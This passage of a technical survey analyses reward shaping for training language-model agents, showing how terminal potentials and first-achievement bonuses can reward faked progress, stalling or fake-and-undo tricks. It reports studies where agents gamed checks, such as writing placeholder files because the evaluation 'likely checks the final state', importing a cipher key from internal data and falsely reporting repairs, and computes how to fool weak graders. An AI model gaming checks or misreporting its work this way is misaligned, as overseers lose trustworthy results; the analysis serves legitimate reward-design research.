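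In this example, giving up beats success only if the constant is above about 10.7. A constant of 0.5 is too small for that, but it still makes an immediate failure worth 0.495 and a ten-step failure worth 0.452. An agent that expects to fail therefore has a reason to fail quickly. A negative constant rewards delay instead. If every episode has the same length, γ^T is fixed and the constant is harmless.

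### Tasks that never end

If a discounted task has no end, even an error that lasts forever cancels. Suppose the sales agent creates an empty file at step 3 and keeps it for good, with γ = 0.99. Step 3 contributes γ³ × 0.5, or about 0.485, to the return. On every later step, the agent loses 0.005 for staying at a potential of 0.5. The discounted sum of these losses is a geometric series:

−0.005 × (γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵ + …) = −0.005 × γ³/(1 − γ) = −0.5 × γ³

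This is exactly the amount that the agent gained at step 3.

The agent loses this gain slowly, though. After n steps, it still has 0.5 × γⁿ of the gain, which is 0.452 after 10 steps and 0.183 after 100. The remainder takes 459 steps to fall below 0.005. A step limit of 100, like the one in CUA-Gym, would leave the agent with more than a third of the false reading's value. Grześ cites a similar, more general theorem by Eck and colleagues from 2016, under which shaping without zeroing preserves the optimal policy only in the limit, as the horizon grows. With γ = 1, the agent loses nothing by staying at a positive potential, so it keeps the full 0.5.

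### Goals, failures and submissions

Episodes can end in several ways, and an agent can often choose among them, so the terminal potential has to be treated consistently across all of them.

Setting the potential to zero at the goal can make the reward for the final step negative. If the potential has risen to 5 and the task reward is 1, the last step gives 1 − 5 = −4. With γ below 1, the agent can't avoid losing the 5 by staying just short of the goal, because the small losses on each further step eventually add up to the same amount. With γ = 1, those small losses disappear, so an agent that never finishes keeps the 5, while one that finishes has a total of 1. This is why the γ = 1 case of the 1999 theorem needs every policy to reach the absorbing state.

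Zeroing works the same way when the agent fails. It takes back a positive potential and raises a negative one to 0. That increase produced the reward for stepping into lava in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid. Without zeroing, an agent could create the empty file, crash the machine and still collect 0.5, as long as the program could read the disk afterwards.

An agent that submits its own work controls both the final state and the length of the episode. With the terminal potential kept and γ = 0.99, an agent that creates an empty file on step 1 and submits on step 2 earns 0.490. If it waits until step 10 to submit, it earns 0.452 because of discounting, so faking the work quickly earns more. If the terminal potential is set to zero, the agent earns 0 in both cases.

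A programmer may also zero the potential on submission but forget to do so when time runs out. Suppose γ = 1 and the program grades whatever is on the disk when time runs out. An agent with a correct report then earns 1 if it submits and 1.5 if it waits. An agent with an empty file earns 0 if it submits and 0.5 if it waits. Waiting earns 0.5 more in both cases, so training would teach the agent to stall.

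### Time limits and bootstrapping

How to handle a time limit depends on whether it is part of the task. If it is, as in the sales example, where nothing after step 10 counts, the program should set the final potential to zero. But sometimes the task would continue, and the program interrupts it only to keep training manageable. Many algorithms then bootstrap, which means they add an estimate of the return the agent would have earned after the interruption. Grześ's rule doesn't cover this case, since he assumes that the algorithm sets the value of the last state to zero.

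Let V(s) be the expected future task return from state s. Under shaping, the value becomes V(s) − Φ(s), because an agent that already has a high potential has less shaping reward still to gain and more to lose. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* restates this relation from the 1999 result, in the form of Q-values. If the algorithm bootstraps from an accurate shaped value, its estimate of the whole return is

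G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) + γ^T [V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)] = G + γ^T V(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The terminal potential cancels without zeroing. If the program sets Φ(s_T) to zero in the last shaping reward as well, the first γ^T Φ(s_T) disappears but the one inside the bracket remains:

G − Φ(s₀) + γ^T [V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)] = G + γ^T V(s_T) − Φ(s₀) − γ^T Φ(s_T)

The potential has now been subtracted twice. Suppose γ = 1 and two agents reach the cut-off with the same value, V = 0.6, but only one has a report file. Both have an estimated return of 0.6 without zeroing, but zeroing lowers the estimate for the agent with the file to 0.1, whether the file is empty or correct. An agent that could predict the cut-off would learn to delete its file just beforehand.

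The right treatment therefore depends on what the algorithm adds after the last step. The table leaves out −Φ(s₀), which is present in every case.

| Added after the last step | Potential kept | Potential zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | γ^T Φ(s_T) remains | Nothing remains |
| Shaped value estimate | Nothing remains | −γ^T Φ(s_T) remains |
| Estimate of task value alone | γ^T Φ(s_T) remains | Nothing remains |

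The second row assumes an accurate value estimate. A new value network may output roughly 0 for every state, and the fake-and-leave run keeps most of its 0.5 until the network learns that a state with a potential of 0.5 has a correspondingly lower shaped value. GRPO normally has no value estimate, so the first row applies.

### Taking back other kinds of reward

Some extra rewards don't come from a potential. Intrinsic motivation, for example, rewards an agent for exploring, often by an amount that depends on everything it has done so far. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* describes a way to neutralise such rewards. The agent receives them as usual until the last step, when the program subtracts each one, scaled up because later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.5 on step 3 of a ten-step episode requires a deduction of about 0.536 on step 10.

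This preserves the optimal policies as long as no bonus depends on the agent's later actions. When the agent chooses an action, its past bonuses have already fixed part of the final deduction, and the rest of the deduction will cancel any future bonuses.

The researchers found that, in practice, this version can mislead the agent if the bonuses are all positive. The agent collects small rewards throughout the episode and then a large penalty, so it may wrongly learn that states near the end are bad. Because of the scaling, the penalty in a 640-step episode with γ = 0.995 includes almost 25 times the bonus from the first step. Their normalised version first subtracts the average bonus from each one, so the expected deduction at the end is zero.

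They tested both versions in a small grid world, where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus for entering a position was inversely proportional to the number of earlier visits in the episode. The table shows the results for the largest and smallest bonuses. They counted an agent as converged if it stopped running out of time.

| Method | Largest bonus: steps to converge | Largest bonus: mean episode length | Smallest bonus: steps to converge | Smallest bonus: mean episode length |
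|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Never | 634.8 | 2.95 million | 35.9 |
| Bonus never taken back | 6.07 million | 62.0 | 1.46 million | 37.3 |
| Taken back, not normalised | Never | 634.7 | 2.29 million | 37.1 |
| Taken back, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 | 1.67 million | 36.4 |

The two settings also differ in γ, which was 0.995 with the largest bonus and 0.99 with the smallest. With the largest bonus, the normalised version was clearly best. The version without normalisation was no better than no bonus, although it has the same theoretical guarantee. With the smallest bonus, the ordinary method learned fastest, but its agent then took slightly longer routes than the others. The paper reports variation among 16 parallel processes, not among separate training runs, so it is hard to tell how reliable these differences are.

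Agents were also tested on a cliff-walking task, with ten runs per method. Those with an ordinary novelty bonus or the unnormalised correction never reached the goal. Those with the normalised correction did as well as agents with no bonus.

### Lasting fakes in recent agents

Language-model agents already produce false results that remain in place at the end of an episode, even when no shaping reward encourages them to. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to work in a command line. They found two clear cases of cheating in what they call a light check on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark. In one, the agent had to extract figures from a set of financial documents but accidentally deleted them. It created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the invoice table by hand, noting in its reasoning that the evaluation "likely checks the final state". In the other,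 the agent had to recover a cipher's key by analysing its output, but imported the key from the program's internal data instead.

Both attempts scored 0. The agent's training used only a reward for the final outcome, so neither case tests shaping. But the placeholder files are the same kind of fake as the empty sales report. A check for file names alone would find them in the final state, and shaping that keeps the terminal potential would reward them.

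Ivison and colleagues also had a language model review the scoring scripts of their 14,601 original training tasks, and it judged 76.4 per cent of them too weak to enforce a correct solution. They had the model rewrite most of these scripts and dropped the tasks it could not repair. The success rate on an easier benchmark, Terminal-Bench Lite, was 59.8 per cent after training on the original tasks and 65.6 per cent after training on the repaired set. They think this is probably because the agent had fewer shortcuts to learn. Zeroing a potential only affects the shaping reward, so it could not have produced this improvement. If the task reward relies on a faulty check, the agent can still earn that reward with a fake solution.

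*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents repair faults in running business software, such as a messaging service that has stopped delivering messages. The study ran 3,000 trials with 20 tasks and ten combinations of model and software. The agent has up to an hour but can declare itself finished earlier. The grading program then monitors the system under continuing traffic for 180 seconds. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again. An attempt passes only if the service performs well, the repair lasts and the agent has changed nothing outside its permitted scope.

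In 782 failed trials, the repair was in place when the agent declared itself finished but did not last through the restart or the next trigger. A potential based on the system's health when the agent made that declaration could have scored many of these trials as successes. They all failed because the grading program checked again later.

Most of them were probably honest mistakes. Fu and colleagues looked for deliberate cheating, which they define to include intentionally offering a temporary recovery in place of a lasting repair. They asked four language models to rate the trials, but the models disagreed widely. Among the 2,272 trials that all four rated, GPT-6 Astra put 3.2 per cent in the most serious category, Gemini 3.8 Flash 1.0 per cent, and two Claude models none.

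Fu and colleagues also built an unsolvable version of one task, in which an outside process restored the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had fixed the problem after testing the database during the brief interval when it was working. All 11 failed the later checks. *Incident-Arena* evaluates finished agents and doesn't train them, so it can't show how they would respond to a shaping reward, but its results suggest that whether a false reading persists can depend on when the program takes the last measurement. If a training program took its last reading of the potential during that brief interval, the error would count as persistent and the agent would be rewarded for it, but if it took the reading a few seconds later, the error would cancel.

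## Keeping the terminal potential to reward partial progress

Setting the terminal potential to zero stops lasting false readings from yielding reward, but it also removes the reward for unfinished honest work. Some designers therefore keep the terminal potential and rely on checks whose readings are hard to fake.

### Groups in which every attempt fails

If the terminal potential is set to zero, shaping adds the same constant, −Φ(s₀), to every attempt in a GRPO group, so it doesn't change the advantages. Suppose all eight attempts at the sales report fail. In one, the agent analysed all the data and made a single mistake in the last table, and in another it did nothing. Both have an advantage of 0, as they would without shaping.

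*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a natural curriculum, because training concentrates on tasks that the agent solves only some of the time. But there may be few such tasks. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) logged the training of a 9-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In 69 per cent of groups of four answers, the answers were all right or all wrong. They also prove that this share is higher than the average success rate would suggest, because problems differ in difficulty. In the extreme case where a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, every group is uniform, although the average success rate of 50 per cent would predict uniform results in only 12.5 per cent of groups.

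Nie and colleagues' remedy, which doesn't use a potential, gives each success an advantage of 1 and each failure an advantage of −1, regardless of the rest of the group. With groups of four, the model reached 73.8 per cent accuracy on GSM8K across seven runs, against 28.4 per cent with the standard method. A group with no successes now affects training, but a near miss still counts the same as an attempt that achieved nothing. *Learning from Failures* (2026) points out a similar weakness in ordinary GRPO, where all the failures in a group that contains a success get negative advantages, regardless of how much they got right. Ranking failures requires a reward that depends on how far each attempt got, and keeping the terminal potential is a direct way to provide one.

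### An early case for keeping it

Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, before language-model agents were common. Their method first solves a simplified version of the task, such as a map of rooms instead of a grid of cells. It then uses each room's value as the potential of every cell in that room. The task reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and an episode ends at the goal or after a time limit.

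If terminal potentials are zero, all episodes that start in the same state and miss the goal have the same return, so the return doesn't show how close the agent came. Cipollone and colleagues used Q-learning, which learns from individual steps, so a zeroed potential can still guide the agent at first. But by Wiewiora's equivalence, it acts only as an initial guess, which experience gradually corrects. Cipollone and colleagues wanted a bias that would persist. In a grid world with eight rooms, they compared two agents with the same potential, and the one that kept its terminal potential learned noticeably faster.

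Keeping the potential can change the optimal policy, so they added a second learner. The first learner receives the shaped reward and chooses the actions. The second learns from the same steps but receives only the task reward, and its policy is the final result. They prove that this policy converges to an optimal one for the original task, provided that the algorithm is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose, and that every action keeps some chance of being tried. A false reading then affects where the agent explores but doesn't prevent the second learner from eventually finding an optimal policy.

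They also tested mistaken potentials, using one simplified map with a nonexistent passage to the goal and another that added a second false passage. An agent using either map could end an episode in a room with an undeservedly high potential. Larger errors slowed learning more, but the second learner still reached the desired policy, and both maps were more useful than exploring without guidance.

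Without the second learner, the theoretical guarantee is weaker. Cipollone and colleagues bound the loss from using the first learner's optimal policy directly, but the bound multiplies two measures of the map's inaccuracy by 2N/(1 − γ)², where N is the number of rooms. With eight rooms and γ = 0.99, this factor is 160,000, although no policy can earn more than 1 in the original task. The two measures would therefore have to be tiny for the bound to rule anything out. Adding a second learner of this kind to GRPO is not straightforward either, because GRPO normally learns from attempts that the current policy has just produced.

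### How Tev measures progress

In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language-model agents that work on the command line. They train a single policy on the shaped reward and keep the terminal potential. Their dataset, TEV-Gym, contains 1,170 task environments in seven areas of computing and mathematics.

A program generates each environment by first building a complete, correct set of data, such as the customers, products and transactions of a shop. It writes the data to files, then damages them, for example by duplicating some records and deleting others, and logs the changes. The agent sees only the damaged files and has to produce a correct result. Because the program has the original data, it can check whether the agent's intermediate results are correct, which the existence check in the sales example can't do.

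The potential divides a task into milestones, called nodes. In the shop example, these include loading the table of transactions (the facts), linking it to other tables and computing totals. Each node v has a weight w_v, and the weights add up to 1. After every turn, a scorer gives each node a score between 0 and 1 based on the files in the agent's workspace. A node's credit is the lowest score among the node itself and everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. The potential is the weighted sum of these credits:

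Φ(s) = Σ w_v × credit_v(s)

This prerequisite gating limits some false readings but makes others worse. The table shows an invented task with three nodes. The totals (weight 0.4) depend on the facts (0.4), and the summary (0.2) depends on the totals.

| Workspace | Scores for facts, totals, summary | Credits | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the facts loaded | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.2 |
| Fake summary alone | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
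| Correct facts, fake totals and summary | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| All work correct, but the facts check wrongly fails | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The agent gets no credit for a fake summary alone, but once it has completed the earlier nodes honestly, it gets full credit for faking the later ones. A false negative at an early node also removes the credit for every node that depends on it.

### The reward and the groups that all failed

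The reward for a whole attempt is

R = (1 if the attempt passes, otherwise 0) + λΦ(s_T)

with λ = 0.25. There is no discounting, and Φ(s₀) is 0, so the shaping rewards telescope to λΦ(s_T). An attempt passes if the agent submits its work and a strict verifier accepts it. If the agent runs out of turns or tokens before submitting, it earns λΦ(s_T) alone. A complete but unsubmitted solution is therefore worth 0.25, and the same solution is worth 1.25 if the agent submits it.

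Hu and colleagues calculate how often a group of attempts would teach the agent nothing without the second term. If each attempt passes with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, this is 66 per cent at p = 0.05 and 92 per cent at p = 0.01. They accept that other projects can discard such groups when tasks are shorter and failures less common. But in TEV-Gym, an untrained Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3.2 per cent of the environments when given one attempt at each. They train with groups of 24, and if the success rate were 3.2 per cent in every environment, about 46 per cent of those groups would still have no success.

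They also tested 12 versions of the shop environment. The untrained model and a trained copy each made eight attempts at every version, giving 192 attempts in 24 groups. The reward for passing was 0 in all 192, so none of the groups would have contributed to training. But the potential varied within every group. Attempts ended at values such as 0.05, where the agent had created only part of the required table structure, 0.26, where it had partly loaded every table, and 0.69, where the structure and the facts were complete. In one group, the agent submitted incomplete work in two attempts and ran out of context, the amount of text the model can process, in five. In the eighth, it built a complete database, with Φ = 1, but never submitted it.

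These figures show that the potential can rank failures in this type of environment, but not how often it can do so elsewhere, because all 24 groups came from the same generator. The trained model failed all 96 of its attempts, so a graded reward had not solved this task.

### Credit for individual turns

In training, Hu and colleagues don't simply give every turn the reward for the whole attempt. Each turn receives λ times its change in potential, and the last turn also receives the reward for passing. The algorithm then credits turn t with everything from that turn onwards:

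G_t = (1 if the attempt passes, otherwise 0) + λ[Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_(t−1))]

It compares this amount with the group's average at the same turn.

In the sales example, with one turn per step, the fake-and-leave run has G_t = 0.125 on turns 1 to 3 and 0 afterwards. The fake-and-undo run has G_t = 0 on turns 1 to 3, because the loss at step 5 cancels the gain at step 3, and −0.125 on turns 4 and 5, because only the loss remains. The agent therefore gets no net credit for creating a file that it later deletes, but a fake file that it leaves in place earns credit for the turn that created it and the two turns before.

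With this kind of credit, zeroing no longer makes all the advantages in a failing group exactly zero, because each turn would have G_t = −λΦ(s_(t−1)), which differs between attempts. However, these returns depend only on the state before the agent acts. If every attempt is certain to fail, they raise and lower action probabilities at random, and the effects average out to zero. The agent would still learn nothing useful from the group.

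### The comparison with a sparse reward

Hu and colleagues compared training rewards on a smaller, 9-billion-parameter model. They tested it on ALE-CM, which consists of 18 long computing and mathematics tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, with five attempts per task. Each task has its own grader, which can give partial marks. In the table, the pass rate is the share of attempts that fully solved the task.

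| Training reward | Mean score | Mean best score of five | Pass rate | Tasks solved at least once | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |
| Passing only (sparse) | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 16.7 |
| Shaped, compared turn by turn | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 9.0 |
| Shaped, compared across whole attempts | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 10.9 |
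| Potential itself paid on every turn | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 9.7 |

The shaped reward raised the mean score by 0.04 over the sparse reward and took little more than half the computing time per step. The program discards groups in which all rewards are equal and samples new ones. Steps with the sparse reward probably took longer because the program had to replace more groups.

The evidence that shaping leads to more complete solutions is much weaker. With 90 attempts, a difference of 0.01 in the pass rate is about one attempt. The rise from 0.06 to 0.11 in the next column means the agent solved two tasks at least once instead of one. With the same reward, these small gains disappeared when the algorithm compared turns across whole attempts. Hu and colleagues list a single random seed for their training runs, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

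The larger model, TEV-27B, improved more clearly. On ALE-CM, its pass rate on individual attempts rose from 0.12 to 0.16, and the share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts rose from 0.17 to 0.28. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also solved 0.28 of the tasks at least once, but their pass rate on individual attempts was higher, at 0.28. Hu and colleagues give no benchmark scores for a 27-billion-parameter model trained on the sparse reward, so these gains could come from the new tasks as well as from the shaping.

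They present the sparse arm of the 9-billion-parameter experiment as a control for the bias that a kept potential introduces. They argue that if the agent had learned to prefer partial progress to passing, its pass rate would show this. The shaped agents passed at least as often as the sparse one, which makes a large loss on the benchmark unlikely. But an agent could learn a fake that works only in the training environments, and its benchmark results would not change.

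### Which rankings survive

Hu and colleagues state that their reward is not policy-invariant, but a passing attempt still earns more than a failing one, whatever potential the failing one reaches. A passing attempt earns 1 + λ = 1.25, while a failing one earns at most λ = 0.25. Hu and colleagues conclude that a deterministic policy that maximises the shaped reward also maximises success.

A real policy passes only some of the time, and its average reward also depends on how its failures end. If a policy passes with probability p and its failures have an average final potential of Φ̄, its expected reward is

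p(1 + λ) + (1 − p)λΦ̄

For example, a policy that passes 10 per cent of the time and whose failures average 0.9 earns a shaped reward of 0.125 + 0.2025 = 0.3275. A policy that passes twice as often, but whose failures average 0.2, earns less: 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

Hu and colleagues derive a limit on such reversals. Let p₁ be the lower of two success probabilities and p₂ the higher. The less successful policy gains most if its failures have a potential of 1 and the other policy's failures have a potential of 0. Even then, it wins only if

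p₂ − p₁ < λ(1 − p₁)/(1 + λ)

The right-hand side is at most λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.2 for λ = 0.25. The derivation uses only the range of Φ and the reward of 1.25 for passing, so the bound also holds when the potential is wrong, as long as every passing attempt still gets Φ = 1. False readings on failed attempts then cannot outweigh a difference of 20 percentage points or more in success rate.

### When a lasting fake beats honest work

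Hu and colleagues don't apply their bound to faked progress, but the threshold follows from their reward by simple arithmetic. Suppose a policy can always produce a fake with final potential f, which the verifier then rejects. It earns λf every time. An honest policy earns less than this if

p < λ(f − Φ̄)/[1 + λ(1 − Φ̄)]

The table gives this threshold for λ = 0.25. An honest policy with a success rate below the threshold earns less than the fake. The values 0.90 and 0.69 are two of the levels at which attempts ended in the shop environment.

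| Final potential of the fake | Honest failures average 0 | Honest failures average 0.25 | Honest failures average 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15.8% | 11.1% |
| 0.90 | 18% | 13.7% | 8.9% |
| 0.69 | 13.8% | 9.3% | 4.2% |

Partial credit for honest work makes faking less attractive, but an untrained agent's success rate is often well below these thresholds. At the 3.2 per cent success rate of the untrained 27-billion-parameter model, honest failures would need an average potential of about 0.87 to match a fake with Φ = 1. False negatives raise the required success rate. If the scorer gave all honest work a potential of 0, even when the verifier accepted it, a pass would be worth 1 instead of 1.25, and faking would earn more than honest work at any success rate below 25 per cent.

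A smaller λ lowers the threshold. With λ = 0.05, and assuming failed honest work gets no reward, a perfect fake has a higher expected reward than honest work only if honest work succeeds less than 4.8 per cent of the time. However, the training algorithm doesn't use expected rewards directly.

### One fake in a group of failures

Suppose one of eight failed attempts contains a fake with Φ = 1 and the other seven have Φ = 0. The rewards are λ and seven zeros, their mean is λ/8, and their standard deviation is λ√7/8. The advantage of the fake is therefore

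(λ − λ/8)/(λ√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

The coefficient λ cancels, as the size of the potential did in the earlier group of one fake and three idle runs. This holds as long as the fake's reward is much larger than the constant that programs add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. In a group of 24, the fake's normalized advantage is √23, or about 4.80.

Without the division, the fake's advantage is 7λ/8, or about 0.22 for λ = 0.25, compared with 1.09 for an honest success among seven zeros. It is not entirely clear which version Hu and colleagues used, because their main formula includes the division but their account of the training procedure mentions only subtracting the mean. That procedure uses DPPO, a method from *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), to limit how far each update can move the policy.

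Honest successes in the group quickly reduce the fake's advantage. The table again assumes groups of eight, λ = 0.25 and a fake with Φ = 1.

| Rest of the group | Fake's advantage with division | Fake's advantage without division |
|---|---|---|
| Seven failures with Φ = 0 | 2.65 | 0.22 |
| One honest success, six failures with Φ = 0 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two honest successes, five failures with Φ = 0 | −0.18 | −0.09 |

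Honest partial progress helps less. If the seven other failures end at 0.05, 0.26, 0.26, 0.69, 0.69, 0.78 and 0.90, the fake's advantage with division is still 1.31, compared with 1.00 for the best honest failure. A lasting fake is therefore rewarded most early in training and on the hardest tasks, where honest successes are rare. Hu and colleagues kept the terminal potential for these same cases.

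A fake that spreads through the policy may then be hard to remove. If all 24 attempts in a group end with the same fake, their rewards are equal and the program discards the group. The task then stops affecting training until an attempt does something different. An honest pass would have a very large advantage, but by then the agent may have little chance of producing one.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that λ cancels. They cite Wang's *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), in which agents collapsed when an unsuitable shaping reward dominated groups of failures. They write that their own method is safe "only because Φ is exact progress" towards the correct result.

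### What the checks have to guarantee

If the reward in failing groups is safe only when Φ is exact, every check that contributes to Φ has to withstand an agent learning to maximise Φ. Hu and colleagues admit an environment only if it passes eight automatic tests, several of which address this problem.

One test applies 14 cheating strategies to each environment. These include empty output, a minimal file with the right format, a copy of the input, answers that work for only one version of the task, and attempts to read hidden files. The scorer and the verifier must both give each strategy 0, so a scorer that gave credit for an empty sales report would fail. Φ must also equal 1 exactly when the verifier accepts the workspace, and it must fall when the agent destroys correct work. The scorer and the verifier share no code, so a programming error in one doesn't automatically appear in the other.

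Passing the 14 probes shows that these strategies don't work from the starting state. It doesn't give a probability that some other strategy will fail, because the 14 aren't a random sample of the strategies an agent might find. An agent in training also searches much more widely. With 192 attempts per training step, it makes 19,200 attempts in 100 steps, and the algorithm reinforces whatever raises the score.

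Prerequisite gating may hide weak checks from the probes. A probe that writes a convincing fake summary but leaves the facts empty scores 0, however easy the summary check is to fool. An agent that has already loaded the facts and computed the totals could earn reward for the same fake. Another of the eight tests partly covers this case by starting from a correct workspace, damaging the cause of each part of the reward, and requiring that part to fall. But a check whose score falls after one kind of damage can still accept another kind of fake.

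The rule that Φ = 1 only for accepted work has a similar gap, since it doesn't restrict the values below 1. For example, in one environment that Hu and colleagues describe, the agent has to find wasteful items among 430 cloud-computing resources. The correct list contains 145 of them, plus three items that appear only in an image. The grader gives 30 per cent of the marks for coverage, which combines how many correct items the agent lists with how few wrong ones. Another 30 per cent is for recommending the right action for the correct items, 25 per cent for accurate savings and 15 per cent for completeness.

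Suppose an agent ignores the usage data and recommends the standard saving for all 430 resources. Its coverage score of about 0.50 earns 0.15. Every correct item on its list has the right action, which earns 0.30, and a complete report earns another 0.15. The total is 0.60, before any marks for the savings figures. This report would fail the strict verifier. Tev's progress scorer is a separate program and may weigh the parts differently, but a potential with these weights would add 0.15 to the reward. An honest policy would earn less than that on average if it succeeded less than 12 per cent of the time and its failures earned nothing.

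The scorer and the verifier can also share a misunderstanding, even though their code is separate. They compare the agent's work with the same generated data, and coding agents helped write them and the reference solutions. Hu and colleagues reviewed each specification and required two independently written solutions to produce identical files, which should expose many ambiguities. But if the specification omits a requirement, both solutions and both graders can omit it too.

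Having two graders allows a useful check during training. If the scorer gives a workspace Φ = 1 and the verifier rejects it, at least one of them is wrong, and a program can flag the case. At Φ = 0.69, a rejection doesn't show that either is wrong, because the verifier rejects honest unfinished work as well as fakes.

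## Bonuses for first achievement: fake, collect, undo

Tev rewards the progress that its scorer measures in the final state. Many hand-written reward functions instead give a bonus when a check first passes and never subtract it later.

For first-achievement bonuses, the training program has to record which ones it has already given. It keeps a flag m for each milestone, which starts every episode at 0. On the first step where the milestone's check passes, the program gives a bonus b and sets m to 1. After that, the check's result doesn't affect the reward for the rest of the episode.

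The table applies this to the sales example, with b = 0.5 and γ = 1.

| Run | Return with first-achievement bonus | Return with shaping, terminal potential kept | Return with shaping, terminal potential zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Fake-and-undo | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake-and-leave | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With first-achievement bonuses, the fake-and-undo run keeps 0.5, compared with 0 under shaping, because deleting the empty file at step 5 doesn't reduce its reward. The honest run earns 1.5, the same as under shaping with the terminal potential kept, so a designer who looked only at successful runs would see no difference between the two schemes.

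### Paying once or paying every time

The flag does prevent a worse problem, which is collecting the same bonus repeatedly. Suppose the program gave a reward of 0.5 every time a report file appeared. An agent that created the file on odd steps and deleted it on even steps would collect five bonuses in ten steps. Its total of 2.5 would be more than the honest run receives. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent exploited the same flaw by riding in circles. With a flag for each milestone, the agent can still fake each milestone and collect its bonus once, but it can't collect more than the sum of the bonuses, however long the episode lasts.

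*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied both kinds of bonus in reward functions written by a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Given a task description, the model wrote a Python function that computed the reward at each step. The function could store information, such as which bonuses it had already given, in a dictionary that lasted until the end of the episode. The study used PPO to train agents on nine grid worlds and four simulated robot tasks, mostly with ten random seeds per method.

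In the one-shot condition, they used the model's first function. In the refined condition, they trained an agent for 500 episodes (in the grid worlds), gave the model the results with warnings about likely faults, and asked for a revision. They repeated this up to three times before the full training of 3,000 episodes. The table gives success rates over the last 100 episodes for four of the grid worlds.

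| Task | No added reward | One-shot | Refined | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of the model's reward functions gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time. Another gave 0.2 once for the key and 0.25 once for the door, but also 0.01 per step for holding the key, so holding it for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. After three revisions, the function no longer had the per-step reward, and the trained agent succeeded in 99 per cent of episodes.

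It is less clear whether the warnings caused the improvement, because the model also received general advice about common faults in the refined condition but not in the one-shot condition. Wang, Tang and colleagues gave both conditions the same advice and compared them across three language models and two tasks. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

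They state that a one-time bonus can still change which trajectories an agent prefers, but they didn't test this with faked achievements. The DoorKey functions read events such as picking up the key from the simulator's record, so there was no proxy check for the agent to exploit.

Their automatic warning for reward hacking would also miss most cases in which an agent wrongly collects a bonus only once. It triggers when the mean shaped reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20 per cent. An agent that collected the bonuses of 0.2 and 0.25 and never reached the goal would average 0.45, and the fake-and-undo run in the sales example earns exactly 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 would catch both. When they tried 0.3, the success rate fell from 94 to 80 per cent on DoorKey and rose from 53 to 74 per cent on KeyCorridor. But each setting had at most five runs, and results varied greatly between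 runs, so the effect of a more sensitive warning on success rates remains unknown.

### Choosing between faking and honest work

How much harm it does to collect one bonus with a fake depends on whether the agent can still do the task afterwards. Suppose first that it can't, for example because the time limit leaves room for only one approach. A fake reliably earns 0.5. An honest attempt earns 1.5 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, assuming the agent saves no file when it fails. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability p, faking has the higher expected return when 1.5p < 0.5, which means p is below one in three. For a bonus of size b, the threshold is b/(1 + b), the same as for a perfect lasting fake under Tev's reward, with b in place of λ.

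As there, credit for honest failures makes faking less attractive. If honest work produces some report file with probability q, correct or not, its expected return is p + bq, and faking is better only if

p < b(1 − q)

With b = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. If honest work always produces a file, faking has no advantage. The danger is therefore greatest for milestones that are hard to reach honestly and easy to fake.

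In *HARNESSMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) prove a related result about bonuses for actions. They train a controller that decides what a language-model agent does next, such as retrieving information, drafting, checking, revising or submitting. A designer might reward checking because careful agents check their work. Proposition 1 states that such a bonus can change which policy is optimal. The proof uses a single-step task in which submitting leads to a result worth 1 and checking to a result worth 0. With a bonus above 1 for checking, the best policy is to check and fail the task.

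This episode has only one action, so the agent collects the bonus only once, but the optimal policy still changes. In the example, the bonus has to exceed the task reward because submitting always succeeds. If submitting succeeded with probability p, any bonus above p would be enough.

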